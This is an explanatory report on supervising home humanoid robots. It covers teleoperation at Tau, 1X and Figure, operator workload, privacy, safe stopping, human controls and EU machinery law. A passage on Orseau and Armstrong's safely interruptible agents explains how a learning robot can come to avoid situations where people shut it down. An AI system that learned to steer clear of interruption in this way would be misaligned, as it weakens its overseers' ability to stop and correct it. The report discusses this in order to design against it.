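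The operators wear virtual-reality goggles and can step in when a robot gets stuck. If something goes wrong, they can make it lie down on the floor, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Tau also requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, so each robot has a second, untrained supervisor.

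In August, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that people mostly decided where the robot vacuumed. By November, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl was saying that it could vacuum and mop without help, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a reporter's account of hiring the service. The robot still needed a human pilot for beds and laundry. On the reporter's first visit, it struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

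Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, though he also said the company was not entirely sure where the robot's limits were. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks effective home cleaning is about a decade away.

Tau had completed only about 200 cleanings by November. Even if none of them had involved an accident, that would be evidence only that the accident rate was below about 1.5 per cent with an operator in control. Koch plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, and a rate of 1.5 per cent would then mean 15 accidents a week.

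1X sells its home humanoid, NEO, for $20,000 or a monthly subscription. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises that the robot will arrive with "basic autonomy". For a chore the robot does not know, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that these sessions also help NEO learn.

There is little public evidence of what NEO can do alone. Fortune (2025) noted that a person had controlled every task in an early test by the Wall Street Journal. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that in an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. In April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that its factory had started full production and that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and internal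 home tests. The company planned to start delivering to customers in the United States that year. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, published after Figure's September test, still treated the delivery dates as plans rather than evidence of widespread use.

Figure, another maker of humanoids, has published a test of robots working without an operator. In September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots that had not trained there. The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5 and had to put away toys, fold towels or make a bed. They completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A model without the same early training on recordings of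 people completed about 9 per cent.

The rules made this a much better test than a demonstration video. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure used one fixed version of the model for each chore, gave no credit for partly finished work, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The result therefore describes what the robots achieved alone, although people had to be ready to intervene. However, Figure measured the result itself, and 420 attempts in 30 homes provide less information than 420 attempts in separate homes.

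At a success rate of 56 per cent, 44 of every 100 chores fail. The rate does not distinguish minor failures, such as a crooked duvet, from dangerous ones, such as a robot falling on someone. Gulf News describes Helix 2.5 as a research milestone rather than a product on sale.

### When several robots need help at once

Suppose each of twelve robots independently needs help for a share p of the time. The probability that two or more need it at once is

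1 − (1 − p)¹² − 12p(1 − p)¹¹.

The first subtraction removes the moments when no robot needs help, and the next removes those when exactly one does. As an illustration with assumed rates:

| Each robot needs help | No robot needs help | Two or more need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 54% | 12% |
| 1% of the time | 89% | 0.6% |

In an eight-hour shift, 12 per cent is about 57 minutes and 0.6 per cent is about three. With one operator, at least one robot has to wait during those minutes, even though at 5 per cent the operator is idle for more than half of the shift. With a second operator, robots would have to wait only when three or more needed help at once, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time.

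These figures are too low for a single operator, because a robot that has to wait needs help for longer, which makes an overlap with the next call more likely. In a standard queueing model that includes this effect, with random gaps between calls and random rescue lengths, the 12 per cent estimate for the time when two or more robots need help rises to about 30 per cent, and the 0.6 per cent estimate rises to 1.3 per cent.

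Current home robots would probably need more help than this. Suppose a chore takes 15 minutes, the robot fails 44 per cent of the time, as Figure's did, and an operator takes five minutes to fix each failure. Each robot would need help about 13 per cent of the time, so twelve robots would need an average of one and a half operators working without a pause.

Appointments avoid part of the problem. If NEO's owners book their sessions, 1X can spread the work over the week and match it to its staff. For example, 10,000 owners who each book an hour a week would keep 250 people busy for 40 hours each. But falls and fires can't be scheduled, so an emergency service still needs spare staff.

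The calculation also assumes that robots run into trouble independently of one another. This is wrong when the robots share something that can fail. In *HELP*, a central server runs one policy for all twelve arms and sends out each update, so a faulty update would reach every arm. The same could happen to a fleet in separate homes. If an update made the robots misjudge the height of a table edge, they might all start dropping cups at the same time.

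Suppose each robot still needs help 1 per cent of the time, but half of that comes from a shared cause that affects all twelve. The probability that two or more need help at once rises only from 0.62 to 0.66 per cent. But in about three quarters of those cases, all twelve need help. If failures were independent, all twelve would almost never need help at once. The average workload is the same either way, so a company that looked only at that would not see the difference.

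A network failure is worse, because it can create the need for help and cut off the operator at the same time. Having more operators would not help if none of them could reach the robot. The operator's equipment can fail too. Weinzierl said the stalls during the reporter's first visit happened because heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. NEO's onboard computer can run its AI without the cloud, which may keep the robot working during an outage, but then no expert can see what it is doing.

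A company can limit shared failures by releasing an update to a few robots before the rest, and by giving operators a second network connection. It should also base the number of robots that may work at once on the worst plausible event rather than the average one. If no number of operators could handle that event, each robot needs a way to reach a safe state without their help.

### What happens to people who watch reliable machines

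In the illustration, the operator of a fleet whose robots each need help 1 per cent of the time has nothing to do for 89 per cent of the shift. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also lose the skills they need for taking over, because they no longer practise them.

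The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, so the job then demands more skill than usual. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a robot arm that keeps adjusting for a loose joint may look normal to a remote operator until it drops something. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which operators rarely have to correct, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

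Later experiments support the concern about attention. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people avoided many such misses when allowed to correct a hasty answer, though in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe still found frequent misses in harder searches. An operator who dismisses a robot's odd movement may not get a chance to correct that decision.

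A person's trust in an automatic system depends on what else they have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people carry out two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored simulated engine gauges. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch did well in either case.

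In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people watched one robot and had no other task, which may explain why they did not trust the better robot too much. An operator supervising twelve robots, with one rescue already under way, is in a situation closer to the 1993 experiment.

The best recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could account for some of the fall. But these doctors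 were still doing examinations every week, which is more practice than a teleoperator gets when the robots rarely need rescuing.

People also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control whenever they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were slower if they had been reading. Drivers hurry more in an emergency. But they already know which road they are on, whereas an operator who switches to one of twelve robots has to work out which home it is in, what it was doing and who is nearby. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 m/s, NEO could cover 2.8 metres in two seconds, so preventing collisions still depends on fixed limits.

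Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is not possible. A robot company could have its teleoperators control the robots manually for some routine chores each day, which would also produce new demonstrations. Staged failures would help keep them alert. They could also alternate watching with other work, as the floor operator in *HELP* does by resetting scenes. All of this takes paid time, which a company planning for one operator per twelve robots should include when estimating its savings.

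### The privacy cost of remote viewing

A person who supervises a robot remotely has to see where it is working. In a home, that means a stranger sees the family's belongings and perhaps the family. This loss of privacy is a drawback of supervision that the financial cost does not include, and it affects visitors too.

Tau's robots have cameras on the head and both wrists, but the company has disabled their microphones. KTVU reports that the operator watches live, and that supervisors and support staff can see the footage after a complaint or a safety problem. Tau's engineers and the contractors who store and process its data also have access. Customers cannot refuse recording. Tau trains its models on the raw footage, with faces unblurred, and says it keeps no cleaned-up copy. Goldberg warned that the cameras could also capture items such as receipts and bills.

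1X gives NEO's owners more control. They decide when an expert may connect, and the robot's ear lights change colour during the session. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the expert can see and hear the home, and that the owner can end a session at any time. According to SMARTmania, 1X promises to blur people in the picture, lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter, and does not require them to share data for training. These are the company's promises, which customers can judge only once they have robots at home.

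Privacy measures can also make supervision less effective. With the microphones off, Tau's operator can't overhear a private conversation, but also can't hear someone shout "stop". Blurring a child's face also hides any sign that the child is frightened. SMARTmania points out that blurring does not hide the letters on the table. The robot also can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter. The designer should therefore ask what the supervisor needs to notice. An outline of each person might be enough to keep the robot at a distance, and a stop button in the room would partly make up for the missing sound.

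When people help robots only on call, they watch less live video, since the camera feed can stay off until a robot requests help. Recording may not decrease, because a company may want the footage to train its next policy, and the audits that find unreported failures need some of it too. A short recording from just before each failure, deleted after review, may be enough for many audits, but Tau's approach to training uses everything the cameras record. Tau plans 1,000 one-hour cleanings a week, which would produce about 1,000 hours of footage of people's homes, and phasing out the technicians would not by itself reduce that.

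## The controls people keep after supervision is reduced

When a company phases out its remote technicians, people still need to be able to stop or pause a robot, take over from it, restrict its tasks, rooms and hours, and decide who may teach it. They also need to be able to freeze its learning, refuse or reverse an update, read a record of what it did and why, and withdraw it altogether. Different people hold these powers. A bystander may be able to stop a robot but not change its software. Its maker can update a thousand robots at once, but isn't there to physically stop one that is about to bump into a child.

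### Stopping the robot

Anyone near a robot should be able to stop it, including a visitor who has never seen it before. This requires a control that a stranger can find and reach, and that works without an account, a phone or a network connection.

In early 2026, staff at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggled to stop a dancing humanoid after someone accidentally switched it to a more vigorous routine. According to VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, one worker held the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Its arms kept swinging as two colleagues came to help, and all three had to duck. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* says the robot may or may not have had an emergency stop. If it had one, the staff do not seem to have known how to use it.

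A pause suits smaller problems. The robot holds still and keeps its place in the task so it can resume when told to. After an emergency stop, the robot should stay still until a person has checked the scene and reset it.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between workstations. The robot's safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires power, sensors and working software. If the balance software fails, the robot can fall even after it has stopped.

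Stopping too abruptly can also tip the robot over. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put it down first. The G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, and delays in the sensors and the network brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover almost 1.8 metres in that time.

Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent. The researchers have not yet reported how reliably the robot stops when someone presses the button or steps into its path.

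Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to predict from moment to moment whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely. Their stopping procedure brings the robot to a standing pose with both arms raised beside its body. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking something up or putting it down. When a stop failed in simulation, the robot's feet typically stayed in place but its upper body hit something on the way to the stopping pose. On the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments and 70 per cent of the safe ones, so it would cause many needless stops if it could stop the robot by itself.

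If a humanoid is moving too fast to stop upright, a controlled fall may be safer. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy and two estimates of whether it will succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few readings. Otherwise its motors only resist movement, which slows its fall. The stopping policy succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated starting positions, but it could stop the robot only at speeds up to around 2 to 3 m/s.

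The two estimates wrongly approved an upright stop in only 3.9 per cent of the cases where it would have failed, and 99.78 per cent of the stops they approved succeeded. These figures imply that the robot would also have gone down in about a third of the cases where it could have stayed standing. That is acceptable in an empty warehouse, but not beside a toddler. Ken Goldberg told CBS News that even after a humanoid falls, it may thrash around and hit someone nearby as it tries to get up.

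Because the stopping policy in this design does not depend on the policy that was running before, developers can update how the robot cleans without retraining how it stops. They should still test the two together.

How to stop a robot safely depends as much on what it is holding as on its balance. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry, describes a humanoid in Xi'an that unexpectedly hugged a student during a dance after signal interference. Nobody was hurt, but if someone had frozen the robot mid-hug, its arms might have stayed closed around her. If a robot is lifting a patient, letting go would drop them. If it is holding a hot pan, either freezing or letting go could burn someone.

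A safe stop therefore takes several steps:

1. A separate controller, which updates to the task policy cannot change, takes over and ignores further commands from that policy.
2. The robot finishes its current step and stands in balance, or lowers itself if it cannot.
3. It deals with its load. It loosens its grip on someone it is holding, lowers someone it is lifting, and puts a hot pan on a clear surface or holds it level if there is none.
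4. It stays still, using power only to keep its position.
5. A light or sound shows that it has stopped, and it stays stopped until a person resets it.

The third step is the hardest to guarantee, because the robot has to recognise what it is holding. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that an interruption may leave even a small cube in an uncertain position. Designers can make the step easier by restricting what the robot may carry. For example, a robot shouldn't carry a hot pan near people if it can't put the pan down safely when someone presses the button.

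### Taking over

A remote operator, or an owner with a controller, can take over when stopping the robot would not solve the problem. They need a current view of the scene and enough practice to control the robot. Taking over fails if the connection is down, the operator is busy with another robot, or the problem develops faster than they can understand it.

The handover can also cause harm. *ROVE* (2026), on teaching humanoids through human takeovers, cites earlier research in which a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's at takeover made the robot's hand jump. For example, if the operator's hand is open while the robot is gripping a glass, the robot may drop the glass as soon as control changes. The software should hold the robot still until the two hand positions match, unless standing still is dangerous.

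### How a stop can teach the wrong lesson

A learning robot may treat being stopped as a result of what it was doing. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. The owner wants it to go outside, because the boxes there matter more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries the robot in, so it earns nothing. The shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, which can teach the robot to stay indoors.

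Whether they do depends on how the robot learns. After each action a in situation s, two common methods move the value Q(s, a) towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, ·)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount, s′ the next situation and a′ the action the robot takes there. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the robot does something else, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, even if a person forced it.

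To complete the example, assume that γ is 0.9 and that each job ends once the robot has sorted, carried or shut down. Going outside earns nothing by itself. Once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. The value of going outside is then

Q-learning: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Sarsa, on average: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45.

Sorting indoors is worth 0.6, so the robot goes outside if it uses Q-learning and stays indoors if it uses Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. A small correction gives Sarsa the property too. When a person interrupts, the software updates the value with an action drawn from the robot's own policy (in the example, usually carrying the box) instead of the action the person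 forced.

The result holds only if the software records a shutdown as a different action that someone imposed on the robot. If it instead records that the robot tried to carry a box and received no reward, carrying is worth only 0.5 on average. Going outside is then worth 0.45 even with Q-learning, and the robot stays indoors.

The proof for Q-learning also assumes that there is a finite number of situations, that the robot can get from any of them to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation forever. A robot in a home satisfies none of these conditions exactly. Once a vase is broken, the robot can't get back to a situation in which the vase is whole, and its makers want it to explore less as it improves. The result also covers only the long run, so it can't be used to predict how long a bias from early interruptions will last.

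Another condition conflicts with safety. If people always stop the robot in the same situation, it never observes what would have happened next. In the theory, a stop therefore fails occasionally, and less often as the robot learns. Nobody should build an emergency stop that way, so a real robot may have to do without part of the guarantee.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. They were unsure about policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of learning the value of each action. They also did not solve scheduled stops. A robot that shuts down at two o'clock every night should take the interruption into account and learn to put down what it is carrying by then.

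Discarding every interrupted attempt can also bias what the robot learns. For instance, if people stop a robot whenever it swings a pan too close to someone, deleting those attempts leaves only the swings that ended well.

Robots should learn from some of the times a person stops them. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the robot's last few actions before a person takes over, and penalises the last one most. It applies the penalties only to the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that they do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a robot hand's software to predict when a person would take over. It uses the prediction to steer the policy away from those moments but leaves it out of the reward, where it could distort the value of everything leading up to them.

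These methods make sense if a person stepped in because the robot made a mistake, but they would teach the wrong lesson if someone stopped the warehouse robot because of rain. The software should therefore prompt the person for the reason afterwards, when they have time to answer. It should not learn from the stop until they have answered.

### Success after a rescue

A takeover can teach the wrong lesson too, as when a person completes a lift after the robot's grip has slipped. *TORL-VLA* (2026), the method mentioned earlier that withholds credit for such rescues, does so with a second set of values. For a short sequence of K robot actions, the target value in this set is

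R − c × m + (1 − m) × γᴷ × V,

where R is the reward during the sequence and V is the estimated value of what comes next. If a person takes over straight afterwards, m is 1 and c is a penalty. Otherwise m is 0. (The formula leaves out a term for the end of the task.)

Suppose an arm's grip on an egg is slipping. Assume that R is 0, c is 0.2, γᴷ is 0.9, and V is 0.8 because a person is likely to save the egg. An ordinary method would assign the slipping grip a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while *TORL-VLA* assigns it −0.2. The policy still learns to copy the person's movements.

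The researchers tested the method on a real arm that placed a cup in a tight holder, closed a latch and moved an egg. Without help, the arm succeeded in 89 of 90 attempts, 30 at each task. When trained without the second set of values, it succeeded in about 80 of 90. This is good evidence that the method improves learning, at least on these three tasks, but the researchers did not test whether it makes reducing supervision safer.

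The method assumes that people take over when the robot is about to fail. In the *Q-OIL* experiment, people tended to step in when progress had stalled. If an impatient supervisor interrupts a slow but sound grip, the software will penalise that grip. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by using the final result to judge only the robot's actions after the person hands back control, so the robot learns less from each rescued attempt.

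### Restricting its work and its teachers

An owner or site manager can restrict a robot to certain tasks, rooms and hours. To follow these rules, the robot has to track its location and the time, and recognize which actions are part of an allowed task. A rule that it may work only when an adult is at home also requires someone to tell it who is there. The rules should be fixed so that learning cannot weaken them.

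People can override a restriction without meaning to. The Cupertino restaurant said its robot had been brought closer to diners in a tight space at a customer's request. A written rule to keep the robot away from tables would not have helped if staff could move it. A restriction can also be too narrow. Banning a robot from the kitchen does not stop it from picking up a knife left in the living room.

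The owner should also decide who may teach the robot, since some people teach badly, by accident or on purpose. The robot needs a reliable way to recognise approved teachers, such as a code or a paired device, although people in the same household often share devices. Voices are easier to imitate. If the robot also receives lessons from other homes, the maker chooses those teachers, and the owner may never know who they are.

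Everyone should be able to stop the robot, but only a few people should be able to teach it. These aims conflict if the robot treats every stop as a lesson, because then anyone who can stop it can also teach it. A child who keeps stopping the robot in the playroom for fun could train it to avoid that room. Software can prevent this by making the robot obey every stop but learn only from those that an approved teacher confirms.

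### Freezing learning and refusing updates

An owner might freeze a robot's learning when the robot is working well, before visitors arrive, or while someone investigates a fault. The maker has to provide a switch that freezes everything the robot learns, because its behaviour can change even when its policy is frozen. For example, Luo and colleagues describe Zetta, a system that adds new recovery programs around a frozen policy in simulation. Changes to saved memories, written skills or a failure detector's threshold can also affect behaviour.

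A robot that has stopped learning can still get worse at its tasks, because the home changes and its joints wear. If its learning stays frozen for months, someone has to keep checking that its old behaviour still suits the home.

Updates usually come from the maker, who has the test results needed to judge them. An owner who receives only a notice and a button marked "accept" can refuse an update but has little basis for deciding. Refusing can also be more dangerous than accepting, for example if the update repairs a brake fault. The maker should therefore say what an update changes and release urgent repairs separately from new skills.

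To reverse an update, someone needs a saved set of compatible parts and the authority to restore it. Reversal fails if the maker has deleted the old version or if that version no longer works with the maker's servers. Restoring a policy may also leave newer memories in place, so the robot might still act on a lesson the owner wanted to remove.

### Reading the record

After an accident, people need to know who was in control. Luo and colleagues recommend recording who acted at each moment, why control changed and which later results the robot may learn from. A useful record also contains what the robot sensed, the action its policy proposed, any change a person or a safety filter made, and the action the robot carried out. If a sensor recorded nothing, the record should mark that information as unknown.

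Such a record shows what happened more reliably than why, because a learned policy outputs commands without reasons. A language model can write an explanation afterwards, but the explanation may sound convincing and still be wrong. Saving the policy with its inputs is better, because an investigator can then rerun it and change one input at a time to see what alters the action.

Often only the maker can read the full record, although the law may give others a right to it. An owner needs at least a plain summary, and a bystander the robot has injured may need the details. The record isn't much use if the maker keeps the only copy and deletes it after a week, or if nobody has time to read it.

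### Withdrawing the robot

An owner can stop using a robot, and its maker can withdraw every robot that shares a fault. The maker needs to know where the robots are, have a way to reach them, and be able to put them in a safe state before disabling them. A shutdown command sent over the internet does not reach a robot that is offline. It could also do harm if it reaches one that is halfway down the stairs or helping someone out of bed.

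A robot becomes harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it. A care home that has reduced its night staff because of a robot can't easily switch it off, even if it has the right to do so. The home needs a plan for doing the work without the robot, and enough people who still know how. Other robots may also keep what the robot learned after it is removed, if the maker has already used that to train them.

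### Real or nominal control

There is a good case that these powers amount to real control. Most do not require anyone to predict what the robot will do. A well-designed stop works whatever the robot has learned, and a closed room stays closed when nobody is at home. People may use these powers only a few times a year, but that could simply mean the robot works well. Many household failures also develop slowly enough for an owner to notice and correct them.

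The opposing view is that people do not really have a power if nobody is watching, informed or quick enough to use it. The restaurant staff were standing next to their robot and still struggled to stop it. An operator who has watched reliable robots all day may miss the one that fails, and an owner who cannot understand a test report does not really decide whether to accept an update. A maker can still cite the button and the settings page as evidence that people are in charge.

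For stopping and taking over, time decides much of this disagreement. A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the robot to respond < time until the harm.

If we assume that a person takes 1 second to notice a problem and 3 seconds to reach the button, the robot, which takes 1.1 seconds to stop, will come to rest 5.1 seconds after the problem starts. That is far too slow for a pan that will tip in half a second and slightly too slow for a robot that will reach the stairs in five seconds. It is fast enough for a tap that will flood the kitchen in an hour if somebody is home, but if nobody is, the problem may go unnoticed all afternoon.

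The sceptics are therefore right about harms that happen quickly or when nobody is in the room, where people have to rely on fixed limits. Restrictions and freezes work without anyone present, but somebody has to set them correctly and know when to change them. For updates and records, information matters more than speed, so an owner with a clear explanation and a week to decide has more control than one who must answer immediately.

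The best way to find out whether people really have a power is to have them try to use it.

| Power | Main holder | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | Anyone nearby | Ask a newcomer to stop the robot while it walks, lifts and carries. Time how long it takes to reach a safe standstill. |
| Take over | Remote operator | Stage a failure without warning while the operator is busy. Time the first useful command and check for a jerk at the handover. |
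| Restrict tasks, rooms and hours | Owner or site manager | Ask for a forbidden task in several ways, and try to send the robot into a closed room after moving the furniture. |
| Decide who may teach | Owner | Have a guest try to teach the robot something harmless. Check its behaviour and stored lessons the next day. |
| Freeze learning | Owner, using the maker's switch | Give the frozen robot lessons for a day, then compare every learned part with a copy from before. |
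| Refuse or reverse an update | Owner and maker | Refuse one test update and install another. Restore the earlier version, time the process and repeat that version's protected tests. |
| Read the record | Owner, maker and investigators | Stage an incident and ask someone who did not see it to work out who was in control and what the robot sensed. |
| Withdraw the robot | Owner for one, maker for all | Withdraw a test group that includes an offline robot. Count how many reach a safe state and check that people can manage without them. |

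The drills should also cover inconvenient moments. Ding and colleagues' plan for testing stops is a useful model. It includes 20 to 30 trials of each condition: a person entering the robot's area while it is walking, picking up an object or putting one down, lost connections, repeated resets, and false alarms. A household can't do that much testing, so the maker should run the full set, and the owner should try the basic controls when the robot arrives and after any update that affects them.

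If a control fails its test, then until someone fixes it, people should supervise the robot as if that control did not exist. For example, if a newcomer can't find the stop button, someone who can should stay in the room while the robot works.

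## What the law requires and who answers for harm

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require makers to build some of these controls into many robots. The main rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. (The European Parliament's early summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives the start date as 14 January, which a correction later changed.) The Regulation governs how makers design, check and sell machines. Separate liability laws determine whether an injured person receives compensation.

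### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The Regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts, including factory arms and warehouse robots. It excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi, that fall under other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment.

A robot vacuum cleaner is probably excluded too. A humanoid that folds laundry is harder to classify, because the Regulation does not define a household appliance. If the maker sold the same humanoid to cafés for clearing tables, the Regulation would apply. An excluded home robot must still be safe under other laws. One of them, the General Product Safety Regulation, lists a product's ability to learn and evolve among the factors for judging its safety.

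### Rules for machines that keep learning

Before selling a machine, its maker must assess the risks. For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must include hazards that could arise later from its intended evolution, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. The maker of a teachable robot therefore has to consider what owners might teach it, but it is hard to foresee what a learning robot will do, and this limits the duty. The assessment should also cover software updates that the maker already plans.

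By law, the maker must also set fixed limits for the machine's safety functions in this assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase.

A self-evolving machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". For a café robot, this could rule out learning to follow customers into the street. However, the Regulation does not specify how narrowly the maker must define the task, and a definition as broad as "helping around the house" would exclude almost nothing.

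The Regulation requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, but it does not specify who must be able to do this or how quickly the correction must work. A machine must normally cut the power to its motors after stopping, which would make a humanoid fall over. Machines may keep the power on if their operation requires this, as long as they monitor and maintain the stop.

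The maker must enable two kinds of record:

- data on how software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines make decisions, kept for one year after collection;
- a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software, kept for five years after each upload.

Both records are kept only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies. The Regulation gives an injured person no right to see them. The decision data concern the safety system, so they may not show why the robot's policy made it reach for something.

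Under the rules, makers must avoid designs that require operators to concentrate on monitoring for long periods, which Bainbridge identified as a problem in 1983. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

### When an outsider must check the robot

Makers assess most machines themselves, but an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must take part if a safety function depends on a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour. One example is a detector that triggers the brakes when it detects a person and keeps learning from its sensor data. The rule applies whether the maker sells the component separately or builds it into a machine.

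A towel-folding policy does not trigger this requirement if a separate, fixed system keeps people safe. Makers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to avoid using machine learning in safety functions.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm that when the learning component is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that component. The maker has to assess the rest, including how the component works with the policy. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's quality system or check a single machine. A certificate for a design can last five years, and a learning robot may change a lot in that time.

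### What counts as self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that learn after they go into use. On a broad one, it also covers systems that learned in the factory and have not changed since. Intertek (2025) favours the broad reading, because a frozen network can also behave in ways that nobody programmed. Most machine-learning systems in use are frozen, so this would greatly increase the number that need an outside check. (Intertek sells certification services and would gain from the extra work.)

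The wording on risk assessment fits the narrow reading better, since it refers to evolution during the machine's life and a frozen detector does not evolve. But the list of components that need a notified body mentions only "machine learning approaches", without specifying when the learning happens, so a maker cannot safely assume that a frozen detector is exempt.

For now, the maker of a frozen person detector sold separately would probably need a notified body whichever side of the dispute is right. Such detectors belong to another category, in which makers can approve their own product only if they fully apply official standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they need a notified body, according to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026). As of August 2026, no such standards existed for AI under the Machinery Regulation.

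The Commission is writing a legally non-binding guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article that tracks the Commission's progress, reported in November 2026 that four chapters were out but that the drafting group had not agreed on the one about AI safety functions.

### Supervising a mobile robot

The Regulation has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which moves and performs its own safety functions without constant human involvement. Where relevant, such a robot must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote person. That person may use it only to stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position and state. They must be able to see the robot and its working area, directly or through cameras. The robot must either work in a guarded zone or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles,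 or do both if the risks require it.

These rules are better suited to a robot that works alone and calls for help than to one that a person often controls. A teleoperator who takes over an arm to keep a glass from breaking does more than the supervisory function permits. The robot's maker would probably also have to meet the rules for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if the operator loses control or an expected signal fails to arrive.

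The robot must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Read strictly, this rule requires a robot to stop if it loses its connection to the supervisor. It may also prevent a company from protecting privacy by keeping the camera feed off until the robot calls the supervisor, because the supervisor must have a complete and accurate view whenever the function is active. The words "where relevant" may allow exceptions, but the Commission had not finished its explanation of these rules by November.

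### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need a third-party check. The Act would originally have applied its high-risk rules directly to machinery. On 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws, so only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to machinery.

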